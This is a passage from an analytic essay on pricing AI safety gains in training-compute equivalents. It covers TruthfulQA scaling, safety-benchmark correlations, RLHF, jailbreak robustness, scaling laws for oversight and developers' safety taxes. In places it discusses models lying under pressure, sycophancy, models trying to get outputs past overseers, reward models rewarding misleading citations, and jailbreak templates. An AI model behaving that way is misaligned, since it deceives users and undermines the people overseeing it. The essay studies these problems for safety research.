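The 3,900 figure is 30 × 130. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on written answers improved preference more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and that reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would. (A footnote in the survey uses 4 × 130 instead, which gives 520, so the inputs are inconsistent.) The 130 comes from scaling a model that had already been fine-tuned, so multiplying it by 30 assumes that models improve with size in the same way with or without fine-tuning. The models in that comparison differ in size by a factor of only about 130, so the results don't show what 3,900 times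 the compute would do.

Preference rises with model size, so a gain in preference can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The benchmarks are a bigger problem, because two of the three, CNN/DM and TLDR, test summarising, which isn't a safety property; the third is TruthfulQA.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. For example, one question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. People judged whether each answer was true, and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. These are the results for plain GPT-3:

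| Parameters | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

The share of true answers falls as models get larger, and the share of true and informative answers is roughly flat from 1.3 billion parameters up, so neither curve can be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. The survey's figure of 130 for InstructGPT comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter model outscoring the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the plain 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 also outscores the 175-billion-parameter version on both measures. By the survey's method, a technique that did nothing would have a gain above 130.

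WebGPT's figure has the same flaw. *WebGPT* (2021) describes versions of GPT-3 that learned to search the web and cite what they found. They then wrote several answers and submitted the one rated highest by a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Davidson and colleagues noted that this improved the 760-million-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA more than moving to the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model has about 220 times the training compute, so they recorded a gain above 220. But moving to the larger model probably lowered the score for true answers, since the plain models just below and just above 760 million parameters both beat the largest one, so any improvement to the smaller model would have been recorded as a gain above 220.

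Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures, although people graded WebGPT's answers and an automated grader marked GPT-3's. WebGPT's benefit is real, but the figure of 220 is only the ratio between two model sizes on a baseline that doesn't improve with scale.

Lin and colleagues argue that the curve falls because larger models learn to imitate their training text more closely, including its popular errors. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) also classifies the result as unwanted imitation. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the question format wasn't the cause.

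The way they chose the questions exaggerated the fall. They tried out draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and threw away those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. On the other 380 questions, which they didn't filter, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest. The largest did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, though.

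A prompt can also improve truthfulness more than any amount of scaling. When the prompt encouraged the largest GPT-3 to be truthful, its share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1% without any extra training compute. Much of that gain came from declining to answer, since the model replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. Its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

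WebGPT's share of true and informative answers rises with model size, so a later improvement to WebGPT could be converted into an equivalent increase in compute using that curve. The largest InstructGPT and Gopher models also improved with size on a multiple-choice version of the test, though very slowly. Lin and colleagues extended InstructGPT's line and found that a model with 10²⁰ parameters, about 570 million times the size of GPT-3, would score 48%, against 95% for people. They expected faster progress in practice, and the line rests on only three models, but it shows that even on a rising curve, a gain can be equivalent to more compute than anyone could use.

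### Which safety measures follow training compute

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, was the largest attempt to sort safety tests by this criterion. It examined how many of them mostly measure general capability. A developer can raise the score on such a test by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

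They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability tests and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which explained about 71% of the variation in scores, and used it as each model's capability score. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, and compared the models' ranking on each one with their ranking by capability and by training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models. A rank correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, 0% that they have no relationship, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

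| Safety property | Test | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 83.1% |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 81.6% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79.8% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 2.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −31.6% |
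| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −91.1% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety properties correlate with scale at least as strongly as capability tests correlate with each other. Sycophancy and weapons knowledge get worse with scale, and the properties in between have no clear trend. With 21 models, a correlation weaker than about 43% in either direction can't be distinguished from chance, so the jailbreak results are as consistent with no trend as with a slight decline.

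TruthfulQA is now at the top of the table, although larger GPT-3 models did worse on it. Lin and colleagues had found the same fall in the multiple-choice format, so the format doesn't explain the change. Fine-tuning for chat doesn't fully explain it either, since models without it also had a high correlation with capability, 69.7%. The team's forum summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, lists the version with written answers among the highly correlated tests too. Two possible causes are that training text had changed since 2021 and that the questions had been public for three years. Whatever the cause, an improvement in truthfulness that had no compute equivalent on GPT-3's curve might have one on the curve of later models.

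A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a safety gain has a usable compute equivalent, because it compares only the order of the models and not the size of the differences. We also need the slope, which is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. If the score rose by only a tenth of a point each time, the correlation would be 100%, but a 10-point improvement would be equivalent to using 10¹⁰⁰ times the compute.

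**A price for the wrong thing.** Even a steep curve may measure something other than the safety property. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and what turned out to be true, and lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, it is

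Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the score measures calibration, while the second shrinks as an already accurate model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time but assigns 90% confidence to every answer scores 0.04 + 0.21, or 0.25. Correcting its confidence to 70% lowers the score to 0.21. A larger model that is right 78% of the time and assigns 98% confidence to every answer also scores 0.21, though it is just as overconfident as the original. Finding the compute at which a baseline curve reaches the corrected score would give a compute-equivalent gain, but the extra compute would have improved accuracy instead of calibration.

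Ren and colleagues found this difference when they compared language models. Across models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of the first term alone had a 20.1% correlation.

Converting a safety gain into compute requires comparing different models. Testing a method on one model shows how many points it adds, but how much compute those points are worth depends on a curve through many models. A natural objection to the correlations in Ren and colleagues' work is that researchers can avoid such comparisons when they test a safety method. If they apply it to one model and hold everything else constant, capability can't explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues reply that people routinely ignore such rules once a test becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for example, reported a bias test's control questions as a safety result, although better models simply answer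 more of them correctly.

Another defence of the correlated tests is that a property can matter for safety even if scale improves it. Ren and colleagues accept that scale may fix some problems, and conclude that researchers should work on the others. The compute unit, however, works best for properties that larger models will improve anyway, and fails for those where safety research is needed most.

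Some of the correlations may not hold as more models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of agents, which are models that take actions with tools. One safety test had a correlation of 0.85 with the knowledge test MMLU across the first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. An apparent tradeoff between recognising safe behavior and refusing harmful tasks also disappeared, with the correlation going from −0.64 across seven models to 0.02 across eighteen. A baseline curve fitted to the first nine models would have given a compute equivalent for safety gains that the larger sample did not support.

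**Honesty after 2024.** *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately, whereas TruthfulQA mixes them. It elicits a model's beliefs, then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, the accuracy of the beliefs had a rank correlation of 87.3% with training compute, while honesty had one of −59.9%. Because honesty didn't rise with compute, a gain in honesty can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, even if a test that mixes honesty with accuracy would suggest that it can.

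The negative correlation doesn't prove that compute causes dishonesty, because the models came from five families that differ in their fine-tuning. *The MASK Benchmark* attributes high honesty scores more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to pretraining. Researchers would have to train one family at several scales with the same fine-tuning to isolate the effect of compute on honesty.

There is also no general scale for safety. Ho and colleagues could combine dozens of capability tests into one scale because models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked this for 56 tests, grouped by the concept each is supposed to measure. Tests of the same capability ranked models similarly, but tests of the same safety concept did not. The safety tests may still be sound, since a concept such as fairness may have several independent parts.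 But a compute-equivalent gain found on one test is weak evidence about another, even when both are meant to measure the same property.

### Counting one gain twice

The 2023 survey classifies RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT, as a capability enhancement, although its developers presented it as an alignment technique. Someone comparing progress in safety and capability could therefore count the same compute-equivalent gain of 3,900 under both.

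The method arguably counts as safety because it trains a model to try to do what the user wants. GPT-3 often failed to do that, and Ouyang and colleagues used the method to turn it into InstructGPT. When users asked for a summary or an answer based only on a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its scores on many standard language tests didn't improve, and some fell, so the method hadn't made the model more capable in general. Defenders of alignment research distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its "aimability", which is how readily people can direct it towards a particular goal.

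The case against starts with Ouyang and colleagues' use of human preference to measure success. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model to win their preference also rewards competence. The prompts were mostly ordinary work for paying customers, with 46% asking the model to generate text and 11% asking it to brainstorm. Ouyang and colleagues themselves say that the labelers' preferences aren't the same as human values. And a model that follows instructions better is more useful to someone with a harmful aim, unless its training teaches it to refuse.

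Ren and colleagues side with the critics because scores on preference tests closely follow capability. This is strong evidence against using the tests to measure safety, but weaker evidence against RLHF itself, which could still reduce fabrication even if MT-Bench is a poor measure of safety.

Both sides could be right about different parts of the gain, so a better approach is to separate them. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain on capability tests, ΔS the improvement on a safety test, and m the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the safety score. Then

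safety improvement beyond capability = ΔS − m · log₁₀ G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique has a capability gain of 10 and raises a safety score by 8 points, and that m, the number of points the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute, is 5. The safety gain taken alone is 10^(8/5), or about 40. But a tenfold increase in compute would have added 5 of the 8 points, and the remaining 3 are equivalent to a gain of 10^(3/5), or about 4. Since 10 × 4 is 40, reporting a capability gain of 10 and a safety gain of 40 counts the factor of 10 twice.

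If the safety property gets worse with scale, the correction has the opposite sign. With m at −5 and the same capability gain of 10, we would expect the safety score to fall by 5 points. A technique that left the score unchanged would therefore have improved safety by 5 points relative to an equally capable model. This improvement still can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, because more compute lowers the score.

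The correction relies on the curve, so a direct experiment would be better. Researchers would train two versions of the same pretrained model with the same amount of feedback. Labelers would judge one version's answers only by usefulness and the other's by both usefulness and safety. After checking that the two versions did equally well on capability tests, researchers would compare their safety on the same requests, with the same prompting effort and inference compute. Any difference in safety would come from the safety feedback.

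The apparent gain from RLHF depends on how well the baseline model is prompted. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time once GPT-3's prompt contained a few examples of following instructions. The odds fell from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, so on a logarithmic scale, a few examples could supply about half of what RLHF seemed to have added.

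### Other units for safety

When training compute can't price a safety gain, some other quantity may.

**Inference compute.** In January 2025, OpenAI studied whether reasoning models resist attacks better when they think for longer. Where they do, thinking time provides a baseline curve even if larger training runs don't. Suppose that an attack succeeds 40% of the time, and that each fourfold increase in thinking halves that rate. A separate safeguard that cuts the rate to 5% halves it three times, so it is equivalent to 4³, or 64, times as much thinking. This figure applies only to that attack. No figure can be calculated where more thinking doesn't help, for instance because the model's rules are unclear about whether it should refuse.

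WebGPT's results allow a real conversion of this kind, though for human preference instead of robustness. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer 68% of the time. That is an advantage of 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, where doubling the parameters added about 0.09. Best-of-64 was therefore equivalent to about 8.4 doublings, or 330 times the parameters. Writing and rating 64 answers takes roughly 130 times the compute of writing one, while a model 330 times larger would take 330 times as much. But the 330 figure is an extrapolation far beyond the largest model, and the team described the trend with size as noisy.

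Robustness is a contest between attacker and defender, so a natural measure of it is how much compute an attacker needs to succeed. If a safeguard raises that from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is 1,000. Ren and colleagues tested every model against a fixed set of ready-made attacks, so their jailbreak results show how models cope with those attacks, but not how much more work a determined attacker would need for each model. Measuring the attacker's compute avoids this limitation.

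However, a defender who makes the model think for longer uses extra compute on every answer, while an attacker can find a jailbreak once and then share it. One set that Ren and colleagues used contained 1,405 jailbreak templates that people had already written and circulated, which the next attacker could reuse with almost no compute. The 1,000-fold gain matters only until somebody publishes a successful attack. Clever people may also find new attacks with hardly any compute.

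**The share of a performance gap recovered.** People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. To study this in advance, researchers let a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. If the weak model scores P_w, the strong model trained on its labels scores P_ws, and the strong model trained on correct labels scores P_s, then

share recovered = (P_ws − P_w) / (P_s − P_w)

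If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the share of the gap recovered is 12/20, or 60%. We can convert this share to compute by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If the strong model has R times the weak model's compute, training it on weak labels makes it perform like a model with R^0.6 times the weak model's compute. For R = 100, that is about 16 times, so imperfect supervision wastes a factor of 6. For R = 10,000, it is about 250 times, and the waste grows to a factor of 40 even though the share is still 60%.

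The share has the same ambiguity as RLHF. It measures how much of a strong model's capability weak supervisors can bring out, and bringing out more of it helps safety but also makes the model more useful. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two tests common in this field, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77% and 92% with training compute. Neither test shows whether a model would deceive its supervisor.

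**Scaling laws for oversight.** Work from 2025 on these laws treats supervision as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get something past it. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between their skills at the game, and each side's skill grows with its general capability. Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute adds a points to the overseer's skill and b points to the other model's. To keep its chance of winning constant, the overseer's compute has to grow as

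C_overseer ∝ C_model^(b/a)

If a is 100 and b is 150, a model with 100 times the compute needs an overseer with 1,000 times as much. A better oversight method can then be measured by how much compute it saves the overseer. Unlike the compute equivalent of a gain in honesty, this measure exists whenever a more capable overseer does better, even if larger models become less safe without oversight.

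WebGPT's reward model, which judges answers, provides a small measured example. Its accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose by about 1.8 percentage points when the team doubled the number of human comparisons, but by only about 0.4 when they doubled the model's parameters. Doubling the human feedback therefore improved accuracy as much as 4.5 doublings in size, which would make the reward model about 23 times as large. But this accuracy is measured against people's judgments, which can be wrong. The WebGPT team warned that its training encourages models to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence. A reward model that predicted those labelers perfectly would approve such answers too.

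## Setting safety and capability against each other

A developer considering a safety measure has to weigh its effect on capability against its effect on safety, then compare the result with other measures. Compute-equivalent figures help only if the developer keeps track of which tests and models they came from, so it makes sense to list them side by side before doing any arithmetic.

### One record for each intervention

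A useful record has four entries: the gain in capability, the tax multiple, the slowdown in the forget domain, and the safety effects that have no price in compute. These are the records of four interventions from earlier sections:

| Intervention | Capability gain | Tax multiple | Forget slowdown | Safety effect with no compute price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | None | 1.06 on general knowledge, 1.6 on related fields | 100 in biology | Relearning biology takes 92 million tokens |
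| Weight-sparse training | None | 100 to 1,000 | None | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
| Constitutional classifiers | None | 1, plus 23.7% on the cost of inference | None | Over 95% of jailbreaks refused, up from 14% |
| InstructGPT | Above 130 on human preference | Above 1 on translation and two reading tests | None | Made-up information in 21% of answers on certain tasks, down from 41% |

The record should also give the reference scale and the compute that the intervention uses. The gradient masking figures come from a model with 254 million parameters, while the classifiers guarded a commercial version of Claude. Expecting the tax of 1.06 to hold for a model like Claude means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

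A capability gain and a tax multiple can offset each other if they come from the same test. InstructGPT's gain on human preference doesn't offset its loss on translation, because better answers to other requests don't help someone who needs a translation. The last column can't be included in the sum, and leaving it out is equivalent to valuing it at zero.

### Adding multiples as logarithms

Suppose that a new training method has a gain of 5 and a safety measure has a tax multiple of 1.5 on the same test. With both, the model should perform like an ordinary one with 5/1.5, or about 3.3, times the compute. Dividing the multiples is the same as subtracting their logarithms:

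log₁₀ 5 − log₁₀ 1.5 = 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52

Logarithms also give sensible averages. If one change doubles effective compute and another halves it, they cancel out, but the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The average of their logarithms is zero, which corresponds to a multiple of 1.

Adding logarithms assumes that each change multiplies effective compute by the same factor whether or not the other is present. Without that assumption, the combined multiple of two changes A and B is

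ln m_AB = ln m_A + ln m_B + i

where i is the interaction between them. It can differ from zero because the two changes overlap, or because one alters the scale at which the other operates.

The interaction can be large. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the steps between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, and got a predicted gain of 21.7 at a loss of 5.3. The measured gain was 7.9, so i was about −1, and multiplying overstated the gain by a factor of 2.7.

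Taxes may overlap in the same way. If safety training and a classifier both block the same harmless requests, adding their taxes would count the lost answers twice. To find out whether two safety measures overlap, researchers would have to apply them to the same model separately and then together.

### Converting a multiple into time

A developer can make up for a tax by waiting until it has more compute. If its training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it makes up a tax multiple of m after t years, when gᵗ = m. Solving for t gives

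t = ln(m) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At a factor of 5, the 6% tax on general knowledge from gradient masking is equivalent to about 13 days of compute growth, and a tenfold tax to about 17 months. Across the confidence interval, the figure for the tenfold tax ranges from about 15 to 20 months.

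This calculation holds training methods fixed. If methods improve too, effective compute grows faster than training compute and the developer catches up sooner. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods multiply effective compute by 6 a year. Combined with a factor of 5 from training compute, effective compute grows by a factor of 30 a year. In an appendix, they fitted a simple regression of capability on compute and release date. It gave a factor of about 20 a year for methods, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40, so effective compute would grow by a factor of about 100 a year. They warn that compute and methods improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression.

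Epoch AI's capability index implies much slower growth in effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) infers from Epoch AI's work that a 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6-fold a year (e^(14/6.5)). If it were growing 30-fold a year, the index should be rising by about 22 points a year.

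| Yearly growth | Where it comes from | 6% tax | Tenfold tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Growth in AI chip sales | 23 days | 30 months |
| 5 | Training compute since 2020 | 13 days | 17 months |
| 8.6 | Effective compute, from the capability index | 10 days | 13 months |
| 30 | Effective compute, central estimate | 6 days | 8 months |
| 100 | Effective compute, simple regression | 5 days | 6 months |

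The estimates of effective compute all assume equal savings at every scale, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as a weakness in the data. Until efficiency is estimated at several scales, we can only say roughly that a tenfold tax is probably equivalent to between half a year and a year and a half of progress.

The top row shows what could happen if growth slows. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more closely on total production of AI chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, every tax would take 1.8 times as long to make up as it does at a factor of 5 a year.

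A constant tax multiple delays a developer by a constant amount of time. With a tenfold tax and 30-fold annual growth, the developer stays about eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay grows only if the tax multiple rises with scale or growth slows.

A tax stated in time can be compared with a lead over competitors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, a lead of t years can offset a tax multiple of up to gᵗ. For a lead of six to seven months, that limit is about 3 to 3.5 if g is 8.6, and 5.5 to 7 if g is 30. A closed developer with a larger tax on cyber tasks would fall behind open-weight models without that tax.

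### Does training compute work as a currency?

Davidson and colleagues offered the compute-equivalent gain as a common currency. Money works as one because a good has roughly one price, the price doesn't change much with the size of the purchase, and people can exchange one good for another. Training compute doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

The compute-equivalent gain from a single improvement can depend heavily on the benchmark. For cleaning the mathematical text used to train Minerva, the survey's summary table lists a gain of about 5 on STEM benchmarks and above 67 on mathematics benchmarks. Suppose that over the same period a safety measure had a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on some safety test. Safety would then be ahead of capability if capability were measured on the STEM benchmarks, but behind if it were measured on the mathematics ones.

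Difficulty explains the difference better than subject does, although the labels suggest otherwise. Davidson and colleagues' more detailed estimates are 1,700 for MATH but only 5 for GSM8K, which is also a mathematics test but an easy one. Their estimates are 5 for a set of multiple-choice science questions and 67 for a set of university-level problems.

Whether capability or safety is ahead on average depends on the MATH estimate. The geometric mean of the four capability estimates is 41, which is higher than the safety gain of 20. Without MATH, the mean falls to 12 and safety is ahead. The MATH estimate is also the least reliable of the four, because it is an extrapolation.

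In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) look at this problem from a regulator's point of view. They suggest that effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if somebody standardised a basket of benchmarks. But benchmarks have no market that could supply their weights, as consumer spending does for the goods in a price index. Researchers also haven't agreed on when in a model's life to measure its performance, or which prompting techniques to allow. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute suitable for use inside a company, but recommend that regulators not use it for now.

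The tradeoff between safety and capability also changes with scale. In the experiments with removable modules, the forget slowdown grew with model size while the penalty on core knowledge stayed about the same, so the tradeoff from removal was more favorable in larger models. An estimate from small models would have understated this advantage in large ones.

Safety and capability can be exchanged in only one direction. A developer whose new training method has a gain of 5 across a broad range of tests can use part of it to offset a safety measure's tax multiple of 1.5 and still have a net gain. Compute is therefore a reasonable unit for capability, including capability that safety measures take away. But a developer can't convert a 100-fold slowdown in biology into 100 times the general knowledge. And the correlations that Ren and colleagues found suggest that more pretraining wouldn't provide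 the resistance to jailbreaks that classifiers do.

### One ratio or a list of figures

Somebody with a fixed budget and twenty proposals for safety measures will want to rank them, and a list of separate figures doesn't do that. A list also lets people pick whichever figure flatters their favourite. For measures that remove a capability, there is an obvious single number:

ratio = ln(forget slowdown) / ln(retain slowdown)

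A method that damages everything equally has a ratio of 1, and a more selective method has a higher one. The ratio also removes a major source of error if the loss curves for both domains have the same exponent. On a loss curve without a floor, the logarithm of a slowdown is ln(r)/a, where r is the altered model's loss divided by the ordinary model's and a is the curve's exponent. A shared exponent therefore cancels out of the ratio, along with any error in it.

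In the Wikipedia experiment, with related fields such as medicine and chemistry as the retain domain, the ratio was about 40 for the weak filter, about 10 for gradient masking and less than 3 for the strict filter. The strict filter therefore did the most collateral damage to those fields for the same slowdown in biology.

With general knowledge as the retain domain, though, gradient masking has a ratio of 79, and the filters have no meaningful ratio because both improved general knowledge, which makes the denominator negative. The ratio is also unstable when the retain slowdown is close to 1. If the retain slowdown from gradient masking were 1.03 instead of 1.06, a difference well within the error, its ratio would double.

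Worse, the ratio can be high for measures that do almost nothing. A filter that removed a handful of documents might slow learning of biology by a factor of 1.2 and everything else by 1.001. Its ratio would be above 180, higher than any of the real methods, even though the model would still know nearly as much biology as before.

A better approach is to set a safety requirement first and then compare the taxes of the measures that meet it. If a developer requires a 50-fold slowdown in biology, only gradient masking qualifies, regardless of the weak filter's ratio. If the developer instead requires that relearning biology take at least 80 million tokens, all three methods qualify and the weak filter has the lowest tax. Either way, the developer gets a single number, the tax at a stated level of safety, without having to decide how much capability a given amount of safety is worth.

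When no requirement exists, it is more honest to list the effects separately. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. In one hypothetical scenario, a policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan reports both results without converting one into the other, so people who disagree about how much a catastrophe matters can still agree on what they are choosing between.

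### Which taxes a developer can afford

How large a tax a developer can accept depends on what the model is for. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because these systems don't compete for customers and everyone benefits from their results.

Suppose each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of automated alignment research, and without any tax the compute for this research costs 1% as much as developing the model. A tax of 1,000% multiplies that cost by 11, to 11% of the development cost. A hundredfold increase would raise it to 100%, roughly doubling the total. That increase is therefore affordable only if the research starts as a much smaller share of the budget, say 0.1%.

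Leike also warned that the taxes could compound from one generation to the next. If the multiple started at 11 and doubled each time, research that began at 11% of the development cost would reach 88% in the fourth generation. Compounding wouldn't matter if a fixed amount of research could find an alignment method that works at any scale. People would then need to raise enough money for that research in time. A delay would matter in both cases, because alignment research has to keep up with the models it is for.

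A large tax also adds little to total compute if it applies to few tasks. A safeguard that multiplies a task's compute by 100, such as having several heavily tested models check each step, adds only 9.9% to the total if the system uses it on one task in a thousand. This follows from the same formula as for best-of-n answers.

It is difficult to identify which tasks are dangerous. If the system also flags 1% of the harmless tasks by mistake, the overhead rises from 9.9% to about 109%. Any dangerous task it misses gets no extra protection. A company can make the sorting easier by routing critical actions through a few controlled points, much as it limits who can make payments from its bank account. Sorting tasks doesn't reduce a tax that is part of the model itself, because the lost capability affects every task.

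The tax that developers need to pay may also change as models become more capable. Write S(C) for the investment in safety needed to keep risk at a tolerable level when the investment in capability is C, with both in the same units. The required safety tax is then S(C)/C. These invented numbers show three ways it could develop:

| Investment in capability | Problem solved once | Constant share needed | Problem gets harder |
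|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10²⁶ | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.1% | 10% | 40% |

If one solution keeps working, the tax shrinks towards nothing as models grow. If new capabilities keep creating new weaknesses, as in computer security, it may never fall. It could also rise to a peak and then decline, in which case developers have to be able to bear the peak, and a low tax today doesn't show that they can. Each level of risk that people might tolerate has its own tax curve, and these curves can lie very far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

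### Safety as a share of compute

Some proposals set aside a share of a developer's compute for safety. The forecasting group AI Futures Project gives an example in which at least 70% goes to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves no more than 5% for capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI in 2023, and that a group of researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

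These shares measure the compute used, not the gains it produces. If a developer puts 25% of its compute into safety research, the resulting safety gain isn't necessarily equivalent to 25% of its compute, just as InstructGPT's 1.6% didn't measure the gain from its training.

Gan's model treats the two kinds of research differently. Capability progress depends on the amount of compute, with a quadrupling doubling the pace, while safety progress depends on the share of compute it receives. In the scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety uses twice as much compute after half a year but, other things being equal, doesn't build protection any faster. The same amount of protection then takes twice as many operations, so even within the model there is no fixed exchange rate between compute and safety.

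Gan measures safety by how much it lowers the hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI. In the starting allocation, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Moving compute from customers to safety, most of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and reduces the services customers receive over the period by 11.5%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. A probability p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), so the cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases.

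All of these numbers depend on how productive safety research is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments instead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times within 30 months. This takes about 17 months if all compute goes to safety and research is as productive as Gan's fit to those judgments implies. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no division of compute could meet the deadline.

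### Safety buffers

Developers have also used multiples of compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A safety buffer is the margin between the capability a model has shown in tests and the level at which it would become dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggested such a buffer to leave room for later enhancements, but a single enhancement can use up most of it. If a dangerous task benefits as much as the benchmarks did, an enhancement with a gain of 5 reduces a sixfold buffer to 1.2-fold.

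Anthropic's original 2023 scaling policy had a sixfold buffer of this kind, which the company dropped in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. The company couldn't confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

The 2024 policy still used effective compute as a trigger, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the change, accepts six months for now but argues that it would be too long once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. Testing each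 final model before release would be safer, but it would delay the release and tempt companies to rush the tests.

The growth rate determines how often a fourfold trigger leads to an assessment. Reaching the trigger takes about ten months if only training compute grows, by a factor of 5 a year, and about five months if effective compute grows by a factor of 30 a year.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer has a numerical effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

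Effective compute still appears in a footnote about AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if, among other conditions, such systems plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, a factor of 81. Every tax would then take half as long to make up, so a tenfold tax would take about 6 months instead of 13. But a competitor's six-month lead would amount to a factor of 9 in effective compute instead of 3.
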